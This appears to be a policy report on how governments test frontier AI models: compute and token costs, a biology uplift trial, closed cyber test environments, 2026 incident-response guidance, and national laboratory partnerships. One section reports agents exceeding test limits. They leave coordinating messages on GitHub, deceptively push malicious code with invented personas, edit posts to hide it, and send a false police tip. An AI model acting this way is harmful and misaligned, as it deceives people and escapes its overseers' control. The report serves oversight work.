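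Testers with too few chips can compress the weights further. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the formula gives 500 gigabytes for Mistral Large 4. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the real file is about 610 gigabytes and needs four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 chips. Compressed files are usually larger than the formula predicts because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Outsiders have compressed the model to as little as 233 gigabytes, but nobody has published a measurement of how much ability it loses. A government that tests such a copy may see less of the model's ability than an attacker with better hardware would.

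Memory is only half of the requirement, because the chips also have to do the calculations. Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. About 52 billion of its parameters are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For 100 million tokens that is

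2 × 52 billion × 100 million ≈ 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP

If training a frontier model takes several times 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, this attempt needs tens of millions of times less computation. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would finish it in under three hours at full speed. Chips run far below that speed when generating text because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, but even at a twentieth of full speed the attempt would take under 60 GPU hours. The difficulty for a small testing body is having 16 connected chips available at once.

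A government buys or borrows the servers for privacy or to change the model. Saving money is rarely a good reason, because Mistral sells use of the same model at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the ten attempts that cost $5,600 with Opus 5.5 would cost $840.

Changing the model can require much more hardware. Training all the weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also has to store a precise copy of each weight and a record of how it has been changing. A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, or 200 chips of 80 gigabytes. Some methods instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition, which takes little more memory than running the model. Testers who want to bring out hidden abilities will normally start with these methods, but if they fail, full training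 might still succeed. The amount of calculation is seldom a problem with either approach, because training takes only about three times as many operations per token as inference, and a set of examples for elicitation is tiny compared with the data used to train the model.

Studying a model's internal activity takes up storage. A model with 60 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, each stored in two bytes, produces 1.2 megabytes of activations for every token. Saving them for a million tokens would take 1.2 terabytes, more than the weights of Mistral Large 4. Testers can save only certain layers or moments instead, but choosing them takes a researcher who understands the method, whose salary soon exceeds the price of the disks.

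### Writing the tests and reading the results

AISI publishes a free software framework, Inspect, that connects a model to its tools, runs tasks in closed environments, keeps records and marks answers. A new testing body can use it instead of writing its own, but the body still has to make many small decisions that affect the score. McFadyen and colleagues, who used Inspect, repeated every run in which a single call to the model took longer than 90 minutes. They also used a second model to stop an agent that kept submitting the same answer. If either rule had been designed carelessly, the results would have included failures unrelated to the model's ability.

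Good tasks take a long time to write. According to Digital Applied (2026), each problem in the hardest part of Epoch's older FrontierMath test came out of a professor's or postdoctoral researcher's project that lasted several weeks. If "several" means three, the original 50 problems took about three years of expert work. Even so, when Epoch revised the whole test in June 2026, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. A government that writes its own secret questions should expect errors too, and fewer outsiders will be able to find them.

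The only estimate of what FrontierMath cost to write is weak. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, used Epoch's job advertisements to arrive at $400,000 to $2 million, with payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, nearly three times as many as the test ended up with, so total payments to authors were probably well below what it implies. Even the low end would pay for about 20 runs of the Erdős benchmark.

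Tasks also become less useful over time. Epoch AI records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026, and once the solutions are public, later models may learn them in training. Secret tasks stay useful for longer, but they become too easy as models improve. If the best models nearly always complete a set of cyber tasks, testers can no longer use it to tell which of two models is more dangerous. A testing body can rent computing time by the hour, but it therefore needs a permanent group of task writers.

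Human baselines are another expense. To measure how well people do on FrontierMath, Epoch AI held a four-and-a-half-hour competition that paid each participant $150 and had a $10,000 prize pool (*FrontierMath competition*). This was cheap because mathematicians need only a room and a few hours. A baseline for a 20-hour cyber attack would take an expert half a working week per attempt, and several experts would have to try it to produce a useful average.

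Someone then has to read what the agents did. In the example above, an agent took 400 steps and left a record of 400,000 tokens, or perhaps 300,000 words, which would take 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 355 runs of AISI's cyber set left records of that length, one person would need more than four years to read them. Reading a sample of one run in 20 would still take 360 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour for a reader who understands hacking, reading the sample would cost $36,000, about ten times the $3,600 that the runs themselves would cost at AISI's measured average.

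Many real records are shorter, and a second AI model can search them for signs of cheating or for runs that deserve attention, though testers then have to check that model's work. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a government should not spend its whole budget on computing.

### A test made of people and rooms

Some questions don't require much computing. To learn whether AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, for example, a government needs an uplift study in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind.

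The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates in the Boston area. It randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to learn five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they produced a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

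The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seem to have helped somewhat with growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with them and 55 percent without. A further analysis of all the tasks together estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to success being 2.6 times as likely.

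The computing must have cost very little. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, so the group with AI models used at most 108 million, about as many as an agent uses in one long attempt. Even at $20 per million tokens, the total would have been about $2,200. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000, before the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff.

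Much of the staff's work went into making the comparison fair, which a testing body cannot do by adding computing power. Hong and colleagues kept the two groups in separate rooms and blocked AI tools for one of them. Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples so that the scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups, and three other people, who also did not know the assignments, decided who had attended enough sessions.

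More tokens would not have changed the result either. Participants who used the models heavily were no more likely to grow cells successfully than those who used them little. Agents usually gain from a larger token budget because they can test an idea and try again at once. A novice has to wait days for the cells to grow and may not recognise a wrong answer from the model.

The trial needed more people. The team had expected 19 percent of the internet group to complete the central tasks, but only 6.6 percent did, which left about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a similar trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had. The result is weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 were harmless. It is better evidence against a very large effect on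 novices, but provides little evidence about the more capable models of 2026.

### Which input runs short

The main constraint on a set of written questions is the supply of good questions, since models answer them quickly and cheaply and a small team can run them on every new release. For an agent test before release, money for tokens matters less than the time available and the speed of the developer's servers. If every run in AISI's cyber set used its full allowance, the set would consume 17.75 billion tokens. Finishing within a week would require the developer to process about 29,000 tokens a second continuously. A testing body with enough money can still fail if the developer's usual customer limits slow it down, so it should agree on a speed as well as a price in advance.

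Extra servers don't shorten a single attempt much, since each step depends on the one before. Astra needed 15 and 16 hours for its two successes in the original Erdős run. A week has room for only two rounds of a test that allows 72 hours, so testers who find a fault in their software after the first round can repeat the test only once. If they have less than a week, as AISI did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, they may not have time to repeat it at all. For tests this long, a few more days of access would help a government more than a larger computing budget.

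Open-weight models have no release date to meet and the price of using them is low. The tester is limited by the need for a group of chips with enough memory, or a much larger group for full retraining, and researchers who can do this work are hard to find. Laboratory trials need people, rooms and most of a year. Hong and colleagues began in June 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models. Such a trial would not fit into any plausible period of early access, so a government has to run it on models already in use and then use less demanding tests to judge how much more capable the next model is.

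## Test environments and how they are kept closed

A tester needs only a connection to a model to ask it written questions, but testing an agent also requires a system for it to work on. Testers therefore build a test environment, a closed computer system in which the agent can attack, repair or operate machines without affecting anyone outside.

The target systems, the machines the agent works on, are usually simulated in software, so testers can start every attempt from a fresh copy and delete it afterwards. The agent also gets tools, which in a cyber test typically means a Linux computer loaded with standard attack software. Some environments connect to the internet, so the agent can download more tools. Logs record every command and its result. A scorer, usually a small program, determines whether the agent succeeded, for example by checking whether it found a string hidden on a target.

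The model normally stays outside the test environment. A control program runs the model's commands inside the environment and returns the output to the model. Only the control program needs a connection to the developer's servers, so testers can examine a closed model in an environment with no internet access.

McFadyen and colleagues left out three of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench because the scorers for those tasks did not reliably produce a score. In the mathematics test, the model's answer was a program, so the scorer had to run it in a closed environment too, with a 30-second limit.

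Test environments differ by field. Energy companies, for example, can upload a model to Mjölnir, a testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and attack it there, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

### "The Last Ones"

In AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", the agent starts with network access, like an intruder who has already broken in. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, which requires mapping the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software operates. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The scorer records how far each run gets, so failed runs are also informative.

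In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

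The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview was probably real. The difference of three runs in ten could be luck, since if the versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second AISI network focused on industrial control systems, which no model had finished before.

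Small improvements in an agent's reliability at each step compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that finished three attempts in ten would be passing each step with a probability of 0.3<sup>1/32</sup>, or about 96.3 percent. To finish six in ten, it would need about 98.4 percent. Real steps vary a lot in difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability can still double the rate of complete attacks.

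A model that finishes "The Last Ones" can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once somebody has given it access. The result is no evidence that the model could break in from outside. It is also only weak evidence about actively defended networks, because the simulation has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts that might get it thrown out of a real network. Failures can also be hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office systems in "Cooling Tower", so AISI could not tell how good it was at attacking industrial systems.

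The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete "The Last Ones". It was therefore becoming less useful for comparing the best models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for test environments with active defenders. AISI's hardened network of December 2026 was a step towards this, but still had no human defenders.

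### Tests that reached real people

The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August that agents had used their open internet access to go beyond the limits of the test in ten of its 122 runs of 25 to 28 July 2026. The agents took 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

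The runs affected each other, so one in five is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. One agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Testers can delete their simulated machines after every run, but that does not remove what an agent has left on someone else's website. RAND also saw one model use another model's progress.

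In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people who pressed the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases this had depended on someone being vigilant.

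AISI had provided the internet access on purpose, so agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. No agent broke out of its environment. AISI had accepted the risk of that access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though other agents exceeded the limits even with correct instructions.

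On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring at the AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. AISI then decided to require teams to justify internet access each time. It also began adding network controls to its simulated networks, monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Some of the security work was unfinished when AISI gave an update on 1 October.

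Other organisations had similar accidents. On the same day as AISI, a second independent tester disclosed attempts to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's models were told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder. The piece counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Australia's Medicare portal. The piece also gives its own tally of more than 80 cases, which is harder to check.

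Some of these cases went unnoticed for far longer than AISI's. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. The practices are meant to prevent "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator set or implied. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. According to the National Law Review, the definition excludes the actions of an agent that an outsider has hijacked with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

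The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, before a run, operators should assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should give each agent only the access its task needs, use each machine only once where possible, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They should also attack their own controls before relying on them, bring in outside auditors, and start only if senior leaders find the risk acceptable.

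During a run, operators should monitor the model, the control program, the host machine and the network, and keep the monitors out of the agent's reach. They can also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if the agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't. After an incident, they should stop the agent, pause similar ones, and preserve the logs, as well as the weights if the investigation needs them. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised and voluntarily share what they learned with CAISSI and the NSA.

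The table compares some of these practices with what AISI did in July and changed afterwards.

| The agencies ask for | AISI in July 2026 | AISI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to listed network destinations | Open internet | Finer network controls, and a justification for any internet access |
| Monitoring during the run | A general security alarm | Monitors that can block actions as they happen |
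| A risk assessment before the runs | Reliance on a judgement about older models | Test designs that assume an agent may exceed its task |
| Rapid shutdown | All runs stopped within an hour of the alarm | Not needed |
| Notice to affected parties | GitHub told before publication, others contacted | Not needed |

Most of what AISI lacked was engineering that a government can buy or build. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the guidance draws partly on CAISSI's own experience of secure testing, so CAISSI should know how to do this engineering. But outsiders may find it hard to check whether CAISSI follows the guidance, because the White House has refused to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If CAISSI itself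 had an incident, it would be one of the two bodies meant to receive the voluntary report. AISI, by contrast, planned to have METR independently review its July runs.

A testing body needs the developer's help to follow some of the practices. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the testers cannot preserve its weights and may not see its full reasoning, so the access agreement should require the developer to keep both. But a body with access to several companies' models can easily follow the agencies' advice to check the facts of an incident with people and with models from a different family.

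Small bodies will probably struggle most to monitor runs that last for days. Automated monitors have to do most of this work, and the agencies warn that an agent's output may contain attacks on the monitor. Stopping an agent can also be hard, because isolating one machine may not be enough if the agent has access to several connected services, as participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A testing body can avoid much of this difficulty by giving agents no access to outside services.

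### Realism and containment

Closing the environment makes a test safer but less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, and an agent without it may fail only because it lacks a tool. Testers will then underestimate the danger. They can reduce this risk by installing common tools in advance and keeping local copies of software libraries. That would supply much of what AISI wanted internet access for, though an agent may still need something the testers didn't foresee.

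Testers can also simulate the outside world, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra. That test produced behaviour much like that seen in July, without real victims, though Astra may have detected the simulation.

Mistaking real targets for fictional ones is more dangerous than the reverse, because the agent has less reason to hold back. Anthropic's instructions invited this error. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could not establish when its July agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they took the situation for a fictional test. It concluded that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

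A closed environment with plenty of tools is usually good enough for measuring what a model can do, since testers should treat the score as a minimum anyway. Live access is worth its risk only when the test concerns a real service that nobody can copy, and the agent should then be able to reach only that service.

### Secret test questions

An open internet connection can also spoil a test, because once questions or answers leak, a high score may no longer reflect ability. One of the AISI agents addressed its messages on GitHub to other agents working on the same challenge. The messages were public, so anyone who read them could have learned about the test.

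In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for secret tests. Outside experts submit a task with an unpublished dataset, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). AITE began with three tests and results for one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. The first tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. A NIST division other than CAISI runs the platform, and the tests do not measure dangerous abilities, so for now AITE adds little to the oversight of frontier models.

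CAISSI's work includes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI and published the first results in October 2026. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models also tended to answer even when they had recognised the possible misuse. Scale stressed that it had kept the questions away from models until the test.

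Whoever operates the servers on which a test runs could keep a copy of the questions. In February 2026, CAISI (as it was then called) looked for companies to host open-weight models and specified that the hosts should not retain data from its tests, according to Hansen in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*.

### Classified rooms

Some questions are too sensitive to send to a developer's ordinary servers, even if the developer promises not to keep a copy. If officials ask whether a model can solve a particular problem in building a nuclear weapon, for example, the question itself may reveal a secret. Officials therefore have to run the model on their own systems.

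A room for classified testing has no connection to outside networks, so staff must bring in and check everything the test needs, including the model's weights, the control program, the tools and every later fix. The developer therefore has to hand over the weights or install the model on machines inside a secure facility.

Machines used for classified testing need to be separate from those used for ordinary work, because a computer that has held classified data cannot normally return to open use. A body that tests a model the size of Mistral Large 4 in both classified and open settings would need four servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips, instead of two. It also could not use idle servers in one setting to cover a shortage in the other.

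People who work in classified test environments need security clearances, which can take months to obtain and are often closed to foreign citizens. The developer's engineers need them too, so if the model does not run properly, the person who could fix it may not be allowed in. The NSA's classified programme for testing frontier models has to work within these limits. NIST plans for AITE to handle sensitive government data, but not classified data.

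An agent in such a room cannot reach real outsiders as long as the isolation holds, so classified testing reduces the risk that AISI ran in July. But it takes longer, because staff have to carry in and check each new version of the model. The developer can also learn less from the result, because testers can tell its staff without clearances that the model failed, but perhaps not which question it answered or exactly what they need to fix.

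## National laboratories as technical partners of the testing bodies

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and some have long had the cleared staff and classified computers that a civilian testing body would need years to acquire. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the department. The others mostly study energy, physics, materials and biology. The department employs more than 40,000 scientists and engineers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025).

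Nuclear knowledge is the hardest part of the laboratories' expertise to replace. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person worked it out from public sources. If a model gives a user what looks like a bomb design, the developer's staff cannot tell whether it would work, and a weapons scientist who told them would be disclosing a secret. Neither an AI company nor a testing body without weapons scientists can therefore properly test for this danger alone. The NNSA can itself test how far a model could help a terrorist group or a state develop a nuclear weapon.

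The national laboratories have less of an advantage in biology and chemistry, because universities and companies also employ people with the relevant skills. But the national laboratories can combine those skills with secret information about what attackers have tried, which university laboratories normally cannot do.

Seven of the laboratories also have dedicated AI testbeds, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. These range from single processors to systems with hundreds of servers, and the department has machines for every level of secrecy, including classified data. It lends testbeds to several other agencies and uses some of them to attack AI models. But many of the testbeds are for trying out unusual chips, including some that imitate neurons, and a frontier model would not run on those chips without a lot of extra engineering.

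The laboratories still need the developer's unreleased model. Under an agreement from 2024, getting it is the Commerce Department's job.

### The memorandum of 2024

The Department of Energy and the Commerce Department signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* in July and August 2024. On the Commerce side, it covers NIST and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The table shows how the two departments divided the testing.

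| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, Energy also tests | Energy tests, no lead named |
| Cyber, autonomy, loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

The Energy Department can test a model before or after its release. In chemistry and biology, both departments may test the same model for the same danger. They intend to share their methods and results, but they did not agree whose finding prevails if the two differ. The memorandum does not assign classified cyber testing to anyone, a gap that the NSA's programme now at least partly fills.

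The Commerce Department leads negotiations with AI companies over access to their models for both itself and the Energy Department, so a developer does not have to bargain with each laboratory separately. But after a classified test of a model for nuclear risks, the Energy Department briefs only Commerce officials who have clearance and a need to know, and only where "necessary and appropriate". The officials who negotiated access to the model might therefore never learn the results.

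The Energy Department promised to tell the Commerce Department which computing testbeds were available, including its largest supercomputers and classified cloud systems, and then to make its "best effort within existing processes" to meet requests. Those processes suit scientists better than testers, because the largest grants of supercomputer time go through yearly competitions, which are too slow for someone who has a model for only a week. However, laboratories can also give out smaller amounts at their own discretion.

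The memorandum transfers no money between the departments, and each pays its own costs. If the testing centre wants a month of work from ten weapons scientists, either the laboratory has to pay their salaries from a budget meant for something else, or the departments need a separate funding agreement. The memorandum is also not legally binding, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

The memorandum between the two departments is still formally in effect. It runs for five years, until August 2029, and neither department appears to have announced its withdrawal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was behind much of the cooperation. The revocation did not end the memorandum because the departments had signed it under older statutes.

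The testing centre's position has changed much more. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI, as it was then called, to stop publishing its model assessments and to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House national security memorandum from about the same time named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. OpenAI and other companies talked to officials about preserving the centre's power.

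This matters to the laboratories because they rely on the centre to obtain models. If developers think that security agencies make the real decisions, they may prefer to negotiate with those agencies directly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because the White House's voluntary testing framework, finished in August 2026, was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

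### The TRAINS Taskforce

The laboratories also work with CAISI through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which dates from November 2024. CAISI chairs it. The original members were the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department with the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

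Members contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory joined, its staff expected to evaluate models before their release and to help decide which safeguards the models need (PNNL, 2024). One of its two representatives was a research psychologist, whose skills would suit uplift studies.

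CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments and let evaluators from across government take part in tests through TRAINS, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. A laboratory scientist can therefore examine an unreleased model without a separate contract between the laboratory and the developer. The disadvantage for the developer is that more people may handle a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

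The taskforce appears to have published no test results, so it is hard to judge how much testing the agencies do together.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The laboratories' best-documented project tested Anthropic's Claude models. In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company did not disclose the findings.

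After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to develop a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it and use it to build the classifier.

They then had to check the classifier without exchanging secrets or customers' conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate harmful and harmless artificial prompts, then ran the classifier on them. The NNSA checked that the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The team used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

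Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful, because the only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts (0.038 / 0.052). If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless.

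The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. That would be a lot in real use, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics is harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 such conversations were real attempts to get help with a weapon, a classifier with the reported detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 95 of those attempts and 999 harmless conversations.

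The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's traffic. For example, it flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together identified as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real conversations, but this is hard to assess because it gave no error rates for them.

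The published figures all describe the classifier, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA and Anthropic have good reasons for keeping the details secret, since a weapons programme might learn from them which questions to ask. A more general finding, such as whether a new model was more dangerous than the last, might be safer to publish. Without one, the public knows that the government examined these models but not whether it found the results reassuring.

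### Testbeds for cyberattacks and power systems

Oak Ridge National Laboratory hosts the Center for AI Security Research, which studies attacks on AI models. The centre works with the Department of Homeland Security and two military research organisations. Its tool Lantern lets researchers evaluate attacks interactively and is meant to give some insight into how a model makes decisions. A companion tool, Photon, evaluates large numbers of models. The centre's director, Edmon Begoli, said that an assessment done by hand takes months, which is too slow for someone who has to deploy a system in a month. He planned to use the laboratory's supercomputers to speed this up. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* gives no test results and does not name the models the centre has examined.

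Livermore's Mjölnir testbed measures how easily an attacker can manipulate a model or make it leak information. FedScoop reported that utilities, equipment suppliers and researchers can use the results to compare models before they install one. The results show little about whether a model could itself attack a power grid. Users also have to upload the model, which requires its weights, so Mjölnir as described suits open-weight models and companies' own models better than closed frontier models.

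In July 2026 the department released Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir that tests language models and agents on both defensive work and attacks in simulated power systems. Testers can change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the network, and measure the effect. They can also make a task harder in steps until the model fails, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

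The first method could help with the problem AISI had in "Cooling Tower", where Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on office computers before it reached the industrial controls. A tester could start the same model directly in the industrial network and see how it did there. The second method avoids the problem of a fixed test becoming too easy for the best models. The department offered Stormbreaker to utilities, grid operators, laboratories and others, but released it without scores for named models.

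Sandia has a similar project, Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS), to evaluate AI in simulated energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. These projects give the government testing environments that CAISI would otherwise have to build. They mainly serve the energy industry, however, and there is little public evidence that anyone has used them to examine an unreleased frontier model.

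### The laboratories as customers and partners

The laboratories also use the models they may have to test. In 2025 Los Alamos moved Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, to a classified network. That August, NNSA (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models for scientists at the three weapons laboratories, who would use them for work such as studying how plutonium ages. By then, Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI on safety projects and on assessing the company's models, and staff across the national laboratories were using OpenAI models for hundreds of purposes.

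OpenAI's models run on Venado, a government machine in a classified network. This is useful to testers because getting a closed model onto such a machine is one of the main obstacles to classified testing. But the NNSA announced the arrangement as a research project, and it did not say whether the models still had their safeguards or whether laboratory staff could inspect their weights.

The Genesis Mission has greatly expanded these relationships. President Trump launched the mission, which the Energy Department leads, in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). By October 2026 it had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

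Companies have a large part in the Genesis Mission. That October, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Anthropic and Google also contributed. A $293 million funding competition required large teams to include a private partner, and companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories among the first 278 awards. The Department of Energy is also developing an open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee, as Bennet reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

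By late November 2026, around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and industry had committed $2.5 billion. Congress had not yet set the mission's fiscal year 2027 budget. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee had proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said that a lack of money was limiting it, which made partnerships important.

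The companies' commitments are more than five times the Senate committee's figure. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies may spread their contributions over several years and the credits may cost them much less than their stated value. Even so, a programme short of public money has a reason to keep its private partners happy.

### Skill and independence

Partnership helps testing because scientists who use a model every day learn where it is unreliable and how to get good work out of it. At Oak Ridge, a team used early access to Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tries out variations of computer code, to speed up scientific software on the Frontier supercomputer. The results depended heavily on how the team defined the goal, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Testers need the same skill to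 elicit a model's capabilities. Companies also bring private models to the laboratories' "AI Jam Sessions", where scientists can try them early.

The nuclear classifier is another example, because it needed the NNSA to write the list of warning signs and Anthropic to put the filter into Claude. A government that kept its distance from developers might have written a more independent report on Claude's weaknesses, but it could not have fixed them directly.

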